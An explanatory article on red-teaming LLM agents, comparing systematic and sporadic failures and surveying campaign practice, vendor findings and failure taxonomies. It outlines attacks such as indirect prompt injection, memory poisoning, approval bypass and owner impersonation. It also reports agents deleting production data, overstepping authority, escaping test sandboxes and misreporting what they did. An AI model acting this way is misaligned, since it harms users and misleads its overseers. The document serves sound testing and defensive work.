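# Red-teaming LLM agents: classifying failures and telling systematic faults from random ones

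## Agents, red teaming and the two kinds of failure

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The name comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. When the system is an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the red team looks for harmful actions, such as leaking a file, paying the wrong account or deleting a database. Some failures recur every time certain conditions hold, while others appear in a few runs out of a hundred with nothing changed between runs. The two kinds need different tests and different repairs, but it is often hard to tell from a single red-team result which kind a failure is.

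### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools. A program sends the model a task along with descriptions of the tools, such as a command shell, a browser, an email account or a database. The model replies with text that requests a tool call. The program executes the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The software around the model is called the harness, and it consists of the prompts, the tool definitions, the memory, the permissions and the loop itself. The model only produces text, so it can delete a file only if the harness executes its request.

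The most obvious reason that testing an agent differs from testing a chatbot is that an agent can act on its own mistakes. A chatbot's bad answer does harm when somebody believes it, but an agent may send a bad email before anyone reads it. The agent's final message is also poor evidence of what happened. An agent can delete the wrong file and then report that the task is complete, so a tester has to inspect the folder and keep the trace, which is the record of every message, tool call and tool result in the run.

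Errors also build up over steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole trajectory as the unit of behaviour, because each output becomes the next input and statistics on single outputs no longer carry over. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps were independent and the agent never recovered from a mistake, it would finish correctly about 82% of the time. Neither assumption is safe, because a misread file name at step 3 can spoil step 9, and an error message at step 10 can put the agent back on course. Testers therefore have to run the whole task, since they can't work out how often it succeeds from the accuracy of the steps alone.

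The harness can fail as well as the model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) deals with bugs that occur only when the model does something unusual, such as writing an unexpected tool argument, and the harness handles it badly. For example, the model might write a file path that contains a space, and the harness might pass it to the shell without quotation marks. A different model might write such paths less often, and quotation marks would make them harmless. People often disagree about whether the model or the harness should change.

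Sometimes an agent fails even though no part looks broken. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The model presents it as current, and the technician follows it.

### Searching for failures and counting them

A benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks to estimate how often a system succeeds or fails on a wider population of tasks. A red team searches for failures, choosing attempts that look likely to break the system and changing them as it learns what works. So 12 failures in 40 red-team attempts does not mean that 30% of ordinary sessions go wrong. Passing all 500 tasks in a benchmark is likewise only weak evidence about what a patient attacker would find.

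Testers combine the two activities when they fix an attack that the red team found and run it many times. A test case is the fixed combination of task, environment and attack, and a run is one execution of it from start to finish. The scorer is the rule, program, person or other model that determines whether a run counts as a failure. A red-team campaign is a planned series of attack attempts, with an agreed scope and a report at the end.

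Many of the attacks are prompt injections, which work because a language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the conversation. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instruction in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The indirect form matters more for agents than for chatbots without tools, because the agent already holds the victim's permissions and the victim may have asked only an innocent question.

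### One agent, two failures

Suppose an agent manages a person's email, calendar and documents. An attacker sends a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The agent forwards them, both in the first run and every time the testers repeat it.

The same agent has another problem that doesn't involve an attacker. When the user asks it to delete the old draft of a contract, it deletes the draft in 97 of 100 identical runs and the signed contract in the other 3.

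The invitation exposes a systematic fault, a defect that makes the agent fail in most or all runs whenever stated conditions hold. The lost contract is a sporadic failure, or random failure, which appears in only some runs under the same conditions. The failure probability p is the chance that one run of a given test case fails. It is close to 1 for the invitation and around 0.03 for the lost contract, though 3 failures in 100 runs would also be unsurprising if the true value were 0.01 or 0.07.

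A single run is enough to reveal the invitation problem but will probably miss the deletion problem. The difference is greater after a repair. If a developer changes the system prompt and the old invitation no longer works, that one run is real evidence that the repair worked, at least against that invitation. But if the developer reruns the deletion task once and the agent deletes the right file, the developer learns almost nothing, because that was the likely outcome before the change too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares such cases to "flaky" tests in ordinary software, which can pass or fail without any change to the program, and adds that the developer may be unable to tell a genuine defect from the effects of random sampling or a condition in the environment.

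Sporadic does not mean minor. An agent that handles 10,000 such deletions a day at p = 0.03 destroys about 300 wrong files.

### Where the distinction comes from

Safety engineers made a similar distinction long before language models existed. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's basic standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a plant. It defines two classes of failure, and Ladkin (2018) quotes both definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from the degradation of a component. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but large numbers of parts fail at steady rates, so engineers can quantify the risk.

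Electropedia, the commission's online vocabulary, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like can eliminate (*systematic failure*, 2014). The notes that Ladkin quotes add that repairing the equipment without modifying it will usually leave the cause in place, and that an engineer can bring the failure about by simulating the cause.

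Software doesn't wear out, so under this scheme all of its failures are systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program that fails on a certain input will always fail on that input. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) adds that this holds only if the program is in the same state, and gives this determinism as the reason safety standards set no numerical failure targets for software.

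Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the term "systematic" very misleading because it suggests that probability has no place in the study of software failures. The term means that a fault causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives, but nobody knows when that input will arrive in real use. Operators of deterministic software therefore still need a failure rate, and Littlewood holds that the same probabilistic measures suit both systematic and random failures.

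Programmers separately arrived at a similar distinction. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied Tandem Computers' fault-tolerant machines and divided software bugs by whether they recur when the system retries the operation. A Bohrbug, named after the solid Bohr atom, fails on every retry. A Heisenbug goes away when somebody looks for it, typically because it depends on timing or on a rare condition that has passed by the second attempt. Gray examined the print spooler's error logs on several dozen systems. Whenever a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a twin process retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the twin failed too, and found one among 132 software faults.

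That ratio should not be applied to agents, because Gray's software had been through reviews, testing and months or years of production, which had already removed most of the bugs that fail every time. A new agent has no such history. The count also covers only faults that the software itself detected, and an agent that deletes the wrong contract usually raises no alarm. Gray's remedy of undoing the half-finished work and running it again also works less well for agents, because a retry cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

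Safety engineers and Gray classify failures differently. Gray lists race conditions, in which two parts of a program touch the same data in an unlucky order, among the typical Heisenbugs. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, treats a race condition as the standard example of a systematic failure. Both are right, because a fixed mistake in the design causes a symptom that comes and goes. Testers of agents mostly follow Gray when they speak of systematic and sporadic failures, since what they can observe is whether a failure recurs when they repeat the test.

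### Why sampled output fits neither class

Under the IEC definitions, the deletion of the contract resembles a systematic failure because only a design change will eliminate it. But no one can point to a cause that deterministically produces it, since the same request gave the right result 97 times. In that respect it resembles a random hardware failure, with a rate that testers can measure and a timing they can't predict, although nothing has degraded.

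*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020), written at the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, proposed treating the errors of AI software as random failures and counting them toward the limit that a safety standard sets for dangerous random failures. The paper called this a "key difference" from ordinary software. However, its worked example is a classifier that learns from a sample of data and gives the same answer each time it gets the same input. The classifier's randomness lies in its training data and in which inputs turn up, and Littlewood had already described the second kind of uncertainty for ordinary programs. A sampled language model has another source of randomness, because its answer can vary even when the input stays the same.

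In its document on AI in road vehicles, ISO (2024) lists a third class of failure, "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors.

Khlaaf objects to measuring software safety through random failures because such measures do not uncover the design problems behind the failures. The objection has some merit. The 3% figure doesn't explain why the agent confuses the two files, and the best repair may be a confirmation step in the harness that has nothing to do with the model's error rate. Khlaaf defines a fault as something in the system and a failure as something that happens, so a sporadic failure also has a fault behind it, whether in the model or around it. But the developer still needs to count failures before and after adding the confirmation step to tell whether it worked.

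### Why identical runs differ

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one.

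Even then, two runs can differ because of numerical non-determinism. Computers round off as they calculate, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends very slightly on the order of addition. On a shared server, that order can change with the number of other requests in progress. When two tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text, and in an agent that text may include a tool call.

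The environment changes as well. A new message arrives in the inbox, a button moves on a website, or a tool times out. An agent with memory also changes as it is used. Richard and colleagues point out that testers are therefore not testing the same agent from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. The provider may also update the model, or the software that serves it, without changing the model's name. If the provider offers dated model versions, testers can pin one, but the serving software may still change. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, but developers can only do this for changes they know about.

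These sources affect a test in different ways. Sampling and rounding scatter the results around a roughly constant p, and more runs will average out the scatter. A changed website or a new model changes p itself. A hundred runs in one afternoon give a decent estimate of p for that afternoon, but more runs that day won't show how next month's model will behave.

Some failures also seem random only because the testers don't know what conditions trigger them. If the testers find that the folder listing timed out in all 3 runs that deleted the signed contract, they have a systematic fault whose trigger they had not yet recorded. Littlewood noted the same thing in conventional software, where failures can be hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs on the machine are doing.

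### The level at which a failure repeats

Whether a failure is systematic depends on what the tester holds fixed. A tester could fix the prompt, the model version, the harness, the state of the environment, and the seed, which is the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. If the arithmetic is also reproducible, the agent is a deterministic program and every failure is systematic in the IEC sense. Fixing all of this is useful for debugging but less useful for judging risk, because users of a deployed agent seldom control the seed.

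Testers more often fix the exact prompt and let the draws vary, and at this level the contract deletion is sporadic. They can also look at a whole class of prompts. Suppose the malicious invitation had worked in only 1 run out of 20. The failure is sporadic for that exact text. But suppose the testers write 200 other invitations with the same hidden request in different words, and nearly all of them work occasionally. The failure is then systematic for the class of invitations that contain instructions, even though no single invitation works reliably. An attacker who sends 50 of them, each with an independent 1-in-20 chance of working, has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

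Conversely, one odd string of characters might work on every run while no variation of it works. The fault is then systematic for that string but rare in the class, and a narrow fix might be enough. The tester should look for what Littlewood calls the set of input cases that trigger a particular fault. A tester who has found one member of the set doesn't yet know how large it is.

The same ambiguity affects the attack success rate, the most common figure in work on prompt injection, because some testers compute it over attempts and others over test cases. In the example of the 200 invitations, the rate would be about 5% if every run counts separately, but close to 100% if an invitation counts as successful when it works at least once in a long enough series of runs.

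## How campaigns against deployed agents are run, and what they report

A red-team campaign against a deployed agent goes through about a dozen stages. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, groups the work into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). Testers who skip a stage often still find failures, but they may be unable to tell what caused them or whether a repair worked. The example here is the email assistant from the previous section, which forwarded messages to an attacker every time and deleted the wrong contract in 3 runs out of 100.

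### Preparing the test

Before testing starts, the system's owner gives written permission and agrees on a scope with the testers. In one commercial engagement, described by a security team on the business and legal site Mondaq, the scope covered the test accounts, the operating environment, the data the testers could read, the actions they had to avoid, the conditions for stopping and a way to report urgent findings. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends also writing down whether the imagined attacker is an insider, which kinds of social engineering the testers may use and what counts as success. For the email assistant, the scope might allow mail only between two accounts that the testers own. Without such a limit, the test itself can cause harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researcher posed as an agent's owner and described an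 invented emergency involving a named man. The agent mailed the accusation to its full contact list and to others, and people were asking about it within minutes.

The testers then list the agent's tools, data and permissions, and the list is often longer than the developers expect. The team in the Mondaq account found that a convenience feature, such as letting the agent install helper programs, could be used to run any command. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, a June 2026 post, advises listing plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions as well as code, and pinning the versions of external tools. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends mapping how the components interact, because testing each one separately can miss failures that arise between them. An assistant that can both read private mail and send mail can leak secrets in a way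 that neither tool allows alone.

Testers also need to know which version of an agent's software they attacked. Shapira and colleagues upgraded their agents partway through the study, so if an attack failed before the upgrade and worked after it, the upgrade might be the reason.

A threat model sets out who might attack, what they can access and what they want. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates attackers who can only type messages to the agent from those who can plant text in a tool's output or write to the agent's memory. Testers without a threat model tend to try the attacks they already know, and readers of their report can't tell whether a successful attack needs an insider. The threat model should also cover accidents, since the email assistant deleted the wrong contract with no attacker involved.

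Testers must also choose between the live system and an isolated copy. A copy lets them restore the same mailbox before every run and harm nobody outside, but it may lack the detail that causes the failure. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt publicly reported agent incidents offline. For destructive tasks they gave the agents a real command shell in a container, because a simulated shell would hide how deletion commands interpret file paths. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes a compromise called shadow mode, in which the agent works on real inputs while the system blocks any action that would write or send anything. Shadow mode shows the first harmful action an agent attempts, but not what it would do after that action succeeded. Testers should also check the isolation, since agents have broken out of test environments that their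 developers thought were sealed, as a later section describes.

Seed cases are the test cases that a campaign starts from. Testers draw them from known attacks, past incidents and the threat model, and can check them for gaps against a published list of failure categories such as Microsoft's. It must be possible for an agent to fail each seed case. Wang and colleagues checked this by running a scripted "reckless" agent through every case before they tested a model. The script had to cause the harm when the hazard was present and no harm when it was absent. Without such a check, a clean result might only mean that the agent had no way to cause the harm, for example because it could not reach a dangerous file.

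### Running and scoring the attempts

Campaigns usually use both automated tools and human testers. The tools generate attack text in bulk, while the testers look for the multi-step attacks that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the tools miss. Some tools cover only part of an agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT tests behaviour that passes through the model but has no native way to invoke tools or check that the system enforces its limits. This stage should produce a log of every attempt, including the failed ones, because the success rate can't be calculated without them.

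Testers keep the trace of each run. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), which studies an agent that emails a small firm's clients, logs every tool call with its arguments and result, plus a running list of recipients and data sources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds memory reads and writes and the messages between agents. If testers kept only the final answer, they couldn't tell whether the email assistant had ignored the malicious invitation, which would be a reason to trust it, or had never opened it.

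The scorer should examine actions and their effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while sending data out through a tool call, and so passes any test for harmful text. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent reported deleting a confidential email, but it had only wiped its local mail setup, and the owner could still see the message in the mailbox.

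Wang and colleagues therefore used a program to decide whether harm had occurred, based on the files, database rows, sent mail and network log at the end of each run. In tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the rebuilt incidents. A program that checks only for damage would count these as passes, so the researchers left them out of the harm rate.

### From a finding to a repair

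The testers then try to reproduce each finding. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* used 15 runs for most conditions. In some runs, but not in others with the same setup, the agent put up to fifty client addresses in a field that every recipient could see. A single run could have missed this problem or made it seem to happen every time.

Reproducing an incident also requires a control. Without one, testers might blame the calendar invitation for a leak that the assistant would have caused anyway. Wang and colleagues ran nearly every rebuilt incident alongside a control that lacked only the suspected cause. Agents using five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause present, and in at most 1% without it. The number of runs limits what a result with no harm can rule out. Wang and colleagues calculate that 15 runs without harm are still compatible with a failure probability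 of about 20%, and 30 runs with about 11%.

Triage orders the reproduced findings by urgency. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* ranks them by severity, which for an agent depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Severity is separate from how often a failure recurs, and a team that ranked by recurrence alone would fix the invitation problem before the contracts.

After a repair, the testers rerun the cases that failed and try some ordinary tasks that the repair might have broken. They also test new wordings of the attacks, because a repair may stop only the original text. Wang and colleagues found that defences which match the text of an action still failed to prevent some of the harm when the attack was reworded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends turning each successful attack into an automated test that every new version must pass.

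They also tested a repair: a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. The warning reduced harm for all five models, but a control note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left most of the harm in place. Extra text alone therefore does not explain the reduction.

The campaign ends with a report, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. For the email assistant, the owner could block forwarding to unknown addresses at once, later move signed contracts to storage that the agent can't delete from, and accept that it will sometimes delete the wrong draft. If the report omits the accepted risks, the owner may carry them without having agreed to them. The report should also give the versions tested and the number of attempts, or the next team can't repeat the work.

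### What Microsoft and NVIDIA found

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked deployed agents for twelve months, and the failure it exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval. Sometimes the testers triggered so many approval requests that people approved them without reading. In systems where the model decided when to request approval, the testers steered it away from doing so. They also split harmful actions into steps that were each too small to need a review. In several engagements, the attack went from an outside input to a serious outcome, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent.

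Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way into the agents, and the testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which the injected text causes the agent to save an instruction in its long-term memory. According to Microsoft, one successful injection is enough, because the agent carries the instruction into later sessions. A sporadic failure can therefore become a lasting one. If an injection works in only 1 run out of 20, every session after that run starts with the attacker's text in memory, although the agent may not obey it each time.

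Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on the agent revealing its tool names, its memory interface or the rules for when it asks for approval, and testers could often get this information just by asking.

Single-step tests miss many of these chains because each step is harmless on its own. For example, an attacker might get the email assistant to add a supplier to the approved contacts list. A week later, the user asks it to send the monthly figures to everybody on the list. Testing either request separately would find nothing wrong. A test of the second would normally start with a clean list, and a test of the model alone would have no list at all. Microsoft's testers found that early contamination of a session was similarly hard to detect, because a monitor has to analyse the whole session and most systems couldn't do this.

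NVIDIA's AI Red Team assessed agents over six months, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and published the results in July 2026 in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. When an agent proved exploitable, the testers usually saw the same four failures, whatever framework it used:

- The agent had no access control.
- Its tools allowed anyone who could influence the model to run arbitrary code.
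- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

The most common problem was a lack of access control. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the company's internal network. Most of these problems are configuration faults, which an administrator can correct without changing the model.

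Fixing one weakness does not always stop an attack, but it can make the attack less reliable. When an agent had strict limits on outgoing connections, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the chat. This was slower and less reliable, partly because they had to restart sessions after the agent began refusing. They still extracted some credentials by working up to the request gradually.

The most common defence NVIDIA's team met was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. The testers regularly defeated it by presenting a false context, escalating slowly or asking for an ordinary operation with a harmful side effect. The team in the Mondaq account had a similar experience with an assistant that could edit the text file containing its safety instructions. Both sources have something to sell, as NVIDIA's recommendations include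 its own sandbox software and the other team offers assessments to clients. But their main advice, to enforce limits outside the model, does not require buying either.

### Two weeks with live agents

Shapira and colleagues ran a much looser campaign. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and messaging channels. Each agent had its own virtual machine, lasting memory, a command shell and access to the chat service Discord, and the agents managed email accounts. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail, and the paper describes eleven cases of failure and five unsuccessful attempts.

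Many of the failures involved people who had no authority over the agent. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to pick out a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when asked for the whole message. Two agents told to reply to each other kept a conversation going for at least nine days.

The most instructive case for repeatability involves impersonation. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed. One changed their display name to the owner's, but the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong. When the same researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, the agent accepted the false identity and went on to delete its own memory and configuration files. The new channel seems to have been the trigger, because the agent had no record there of its earlier suspicion, but anyone only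 counting attempts would have seen a sporadic failure. A researcher repeated the method after the two-week campaign ended, and it worked again. Two successes don't establish a rate, but they are consistent with a systematic fault that depends on a condition the earlier testers had not found.

In another case, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both used Claude Opus 4.6. Their earlier conversations differed, so the cause might be that history or chance. Repeating the request several times from a saved starting state could have separated the two explanations.

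Shapira and colleagues call a failure "contingent" if better engineering could probably remove it, and "fundamental" if the agent's design may need rethinking. They class prompt injection as fundamental. These categories don't indicate how often a failure recurs. Prompt injection may be impossible to remove and still work only some of the time. An attacker can exploit a missing password check every time, even though it can be fixed quickly.

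### Which findings would recur on every run

These reports do not give repeat counts for their attacks, so the findings can only be classified as systematic or random by their mechanism. A fault caused by ordinary software or stored data should recur. An agent without access control will accept a message from any colleague on every attempt. An open network connection, a readable key and a safety file that the agent's account can edit will also be present each time. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* describes a fault caused by stored data. Even when the agent behaved correctly, its mailings included one to five people per run whose eligibility the firm couldn't prove, because a duplicate record held conflicting information about them. That would continue until somebody corrected the records.

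Other findings depend on the model's output, which can vary from run to run. They include Mira's compliance with the file request, the agent that wiped its mail setup and the agents that handed over credentials after a gradual approach. Human approval also depends on the model's output if the model decides whether to ask for it. The safeguard is then as variable as the model, which is why Microsoft recommends that fixed rules trigger the request. With fixed rules, the remaining variation comes from the person who reads the request.

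Many serious incidents require both a permanent fault and an unlucky choice by the agent. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. According to the report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation so that running the software's tests would wipe the live records. The hazard was present in every session, but the agents wiped the records in only about half. In the control, where the tests used a temporary database, the records remained intact in all 15 sessions. A better prompt might lower the rate of deletion, but separating the databases stops the tests from wiping live records whatever the model does.

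### What case reports can and cannot show

Shapira and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that a single case is enough to prove that a failure exists. A detailed case also shows how the steps of an attack fit together, which a table of success rates would not.

Case reports are much weaker evidence of how often a failure occurs. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate rates and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Microsoft describes human-approval bypass as occurring at "very high frequency", but doesn't specify whether that refers to engagements, systems or individual attempts. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents were tested. Testers' habits also affect the ranking. A team that knows approval bypass tends to work will presumably try it early in the next engagement, so it will appear in the findings more often. When separate teams report that instructions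 in a prompt fail to constrain an agent, it is reasonable to believe the weakness is common, but their reports don't establish how often it occurs.

A case report also cannot show what the testers missed. If the *Agents of Chaos* study had ended before anyone tried the false-identity attack in a new private channel, the attack would have counted as one the agents resisted.

Selective publication is another problem. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incident records and corrected 76 of them, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. They then selected the 199 incidents in which an agent's own action caused the harm. Of the 89 that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 76 were prompt injections. Of the 72 that had harmed somebody in practice, only 2 were prompt injections and 62 had no attacker. Language models assigned these labels, but another model that labelled the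 72 cases without seeing the first answers agreed in 66 of them on whether there was an attacker.

A team that planned its campaign from published demonstrations would therefore spend most of its time on injection and very little on agents that delete the wrong file. However, the true share of injections in practice may be higher than 2 out of 72, because the 72 cases include only harm that somebody noticed and made public, and a company is more likely to notice a missing database than a copied mailbox.

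## Failure taxonomies drawn up by experts

A failure taxonomy is a list of named ways a system can go wrong. Red teams use these lists to choose test cases before a campaign and to label findings after it. Microsoft, the software-security community OWASP and the American research organisation MITRE have each published a list that covers agents, and experts chose the categories in all three.

### How Microsoft made its taxonomy

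Microsoft's AI Red Team published the first version of its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. The team catalogued failures it had found in Microsoft's own agents, asked other groups in the company to check and refine the list, and interviewed outside developers who were building agents. It also reviewed code and used threat modelling to work out how an attacker might make each kind of agent fail. Because agents were changing quickly, the team included designs that existed only in research or in plans.

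The white paper calls this work a failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers have used the method since the mid-twentieth century to find weak points in a design before building it. For each part or function, they list how it could fail and trace the causes and effects. Many teams then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The table uses invented scores to show one row of such an analysis, laid out vertically, for the email assistant that sometimes deletes the wrong contract.

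| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Delete a document that the user names |
| Failure mode | The agent deletes the signed contract instead of the old draft |
| Possible cause | Two files have similar names and the model picks the wrong one |
| Effect | The firm loses its signed copy |
| Existing control | None, since the agent reports success either way |
| Severity | 8 |
| Occurrence | 8 |
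| Difficulty of detection | 9 |
| Priority | 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 out of 1,000 |

The priority number is a rough guide, because a rare disaster can get the same number as a frequent nuisance. The occurrence score also combines how often users ask for such a deletion with how often the agent then gets it wrong. A tester can measure only the second, the failure probability p, by repeating the task.

Microsoft kept the descriptive columns and left out the scores. Each entry for a failure mode new to agents gives a description, the possible impact and effects, the kinds of system at risk and a sample scenario. Leaving out the scores makes sense in a list meant for every kind of agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) defines a failure mode as a mechanism through which a system can fail, and a risk as that mechanism together with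 its probability and severity. The harm from a wrong deletion might range from trivial to ruinous depending on the firm, so each team has to supply the scores for its own system.

### The two axes

Microsoft's taxonomy sorts the failure modes of AI agents along two axes. One separates security from safety. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure concerns the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society. The other separates failures unique to agents from failures already known in other AI systems, though these may become more likely or more damaging in an agent.

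The first version has 27 entries, 16 on security and 11 on safety. Only 10 are new to agents. The malicious calendar invitation belongs under "cross-domain prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, which is a known security failure. The contract deletion fits "misinterpretation of instructions", a known safety failure. In Microsoft's similar scenario for that entry, a user discussing one database record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

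The axes can mislead readers who treat them as more than labels for sorting failures. A known failure may matter more than a new one. For example, the white paper describes indirect prompt injection, a known failure, as potentially the most significant failure mode for agents. A "security" failure also doesn't always involve an attacker. In a scenario from the security entry on excessive agency, a manager asks for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent dismisses the employee without asking anyone.

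### What version 2.0 added

Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of attacking deployed agents. It also wanted to cover agents that operate a computer through its screen, which had moved from research into ordinary use, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In 2025 alone, researchers and vendors published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software. The update added seven categories. The definitions below are Microsoft's, while most of the examples are invented:

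- Agentic supply chain compromise means that an outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in written instructions that change the agent's behaviour. For example, a calendar plugin's description might tell the agent to copy every invitation to a stranger.
- Goal hijacking occurs when an attacker's instructions look like part of the task and quietly replace its final goal, as when a supplier's quote tells a price-comparison agent to finish by placing an order.
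- Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions and the coordinating agent doesn't check. A scheduling agent might pose as the finance agent to get a payment approved.
- A computer-use agent visual attack hides instructions in what the agent sees on screen, for example in text too small for a person to read.
- Session context contamination happens when an attacker plants information early in a session that distorts later steps. The attacker might mention in passing that payments no longer need a second signature, and the agent pays an invoice an hour later on that basis.
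- MCP or plugin abuse exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools. A malicious server might override the behaviour of a trusted one.
- Capability or architecture disclosure means that the agent reveals how it works, for example by listing the actions that need no human approval.

### What the OWASP and MITRE lists classify

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The ten entries are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust in agents, and rogue agents.

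OWASP calls these entries risks, but its short definitions give no probabilities, so they are closer to what Reid and colleagues call failure modes. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a real incident or exploit for six of them. For goal hijack, it cites EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The post says the risks are not theoretical, but it names no incident for the other four, which include cascading failures.

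Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe MITRE's list, ATLAS, as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, together with defences. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or staying there, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS is much longer than the other two lists. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the October 2025 version had 66 techniques under 15 tactics, plus 46 sub-techniques.

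| List | What an entry describes | Failures without an attacker | Evidence attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A way of failing, which may be an attack, a weakness or a harm | Yes, mostly under safety | Sample scenarios |
| OWASP | A security risk, usually an attack or a weakness | A few, such as cascading failures | Named incidents for six of ten entries |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that an attacker uses | No | A maturity level and case studies |

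Microsoft's list mixes attacks, weaknesses and effects. Memory poisoning is something an attacker does, insufficient isolation is a weakness in the system, and organisational knowledge loss is an effect on the people who rely on the system. One incident could deserve all three labels. ATLAS avoids most of this mixing because it covers only attack techniques, but this means it can't classify accidents.

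### One incident under three lists

The Replit incident of July 2025, in which a coding agent deleted a customer's production database, shows how far the lists can diverge. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of the OWASP list, classifies it under rogue agents. In his account, the agent hallucinated a maintenance task, deleted the database and then gave misleading answers about it. The overview slide defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious", but an agent can hallucinate a task without being either. A later slide extends the definition to misaligned agents, which fits better but could cover a great many accidents.

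The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy offers at least four categories for an agent's deletion of existing data from a shared database. If the agent misunderstood the user, the failure is misinterpretation of instructions. If it put its own task ahead of the existing data, the failure is "prioritization leading to user safety issues", which Microsoft illustrates with an agent that deletes old database entries to make room for new ones. A reviewer who blames the agent's freedom to act would choose excessive agency, and one who blames the shared database would choose insufficient isolation. The taxonomy classes the first two as safety failures and the last two as security failures.

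ATLAS includes a technique called "data destruction via AI agent tool invocation". The name fits the damage in this incident, but the entry covers the actions of attackers, and no attacker was involved here.

The label affects how a team responds to the incident. A team that files it under rogue agents will probably monitor the agent more closely, whereas one that chooses insufficient isolation will separate the databases, which protected the live records in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction.

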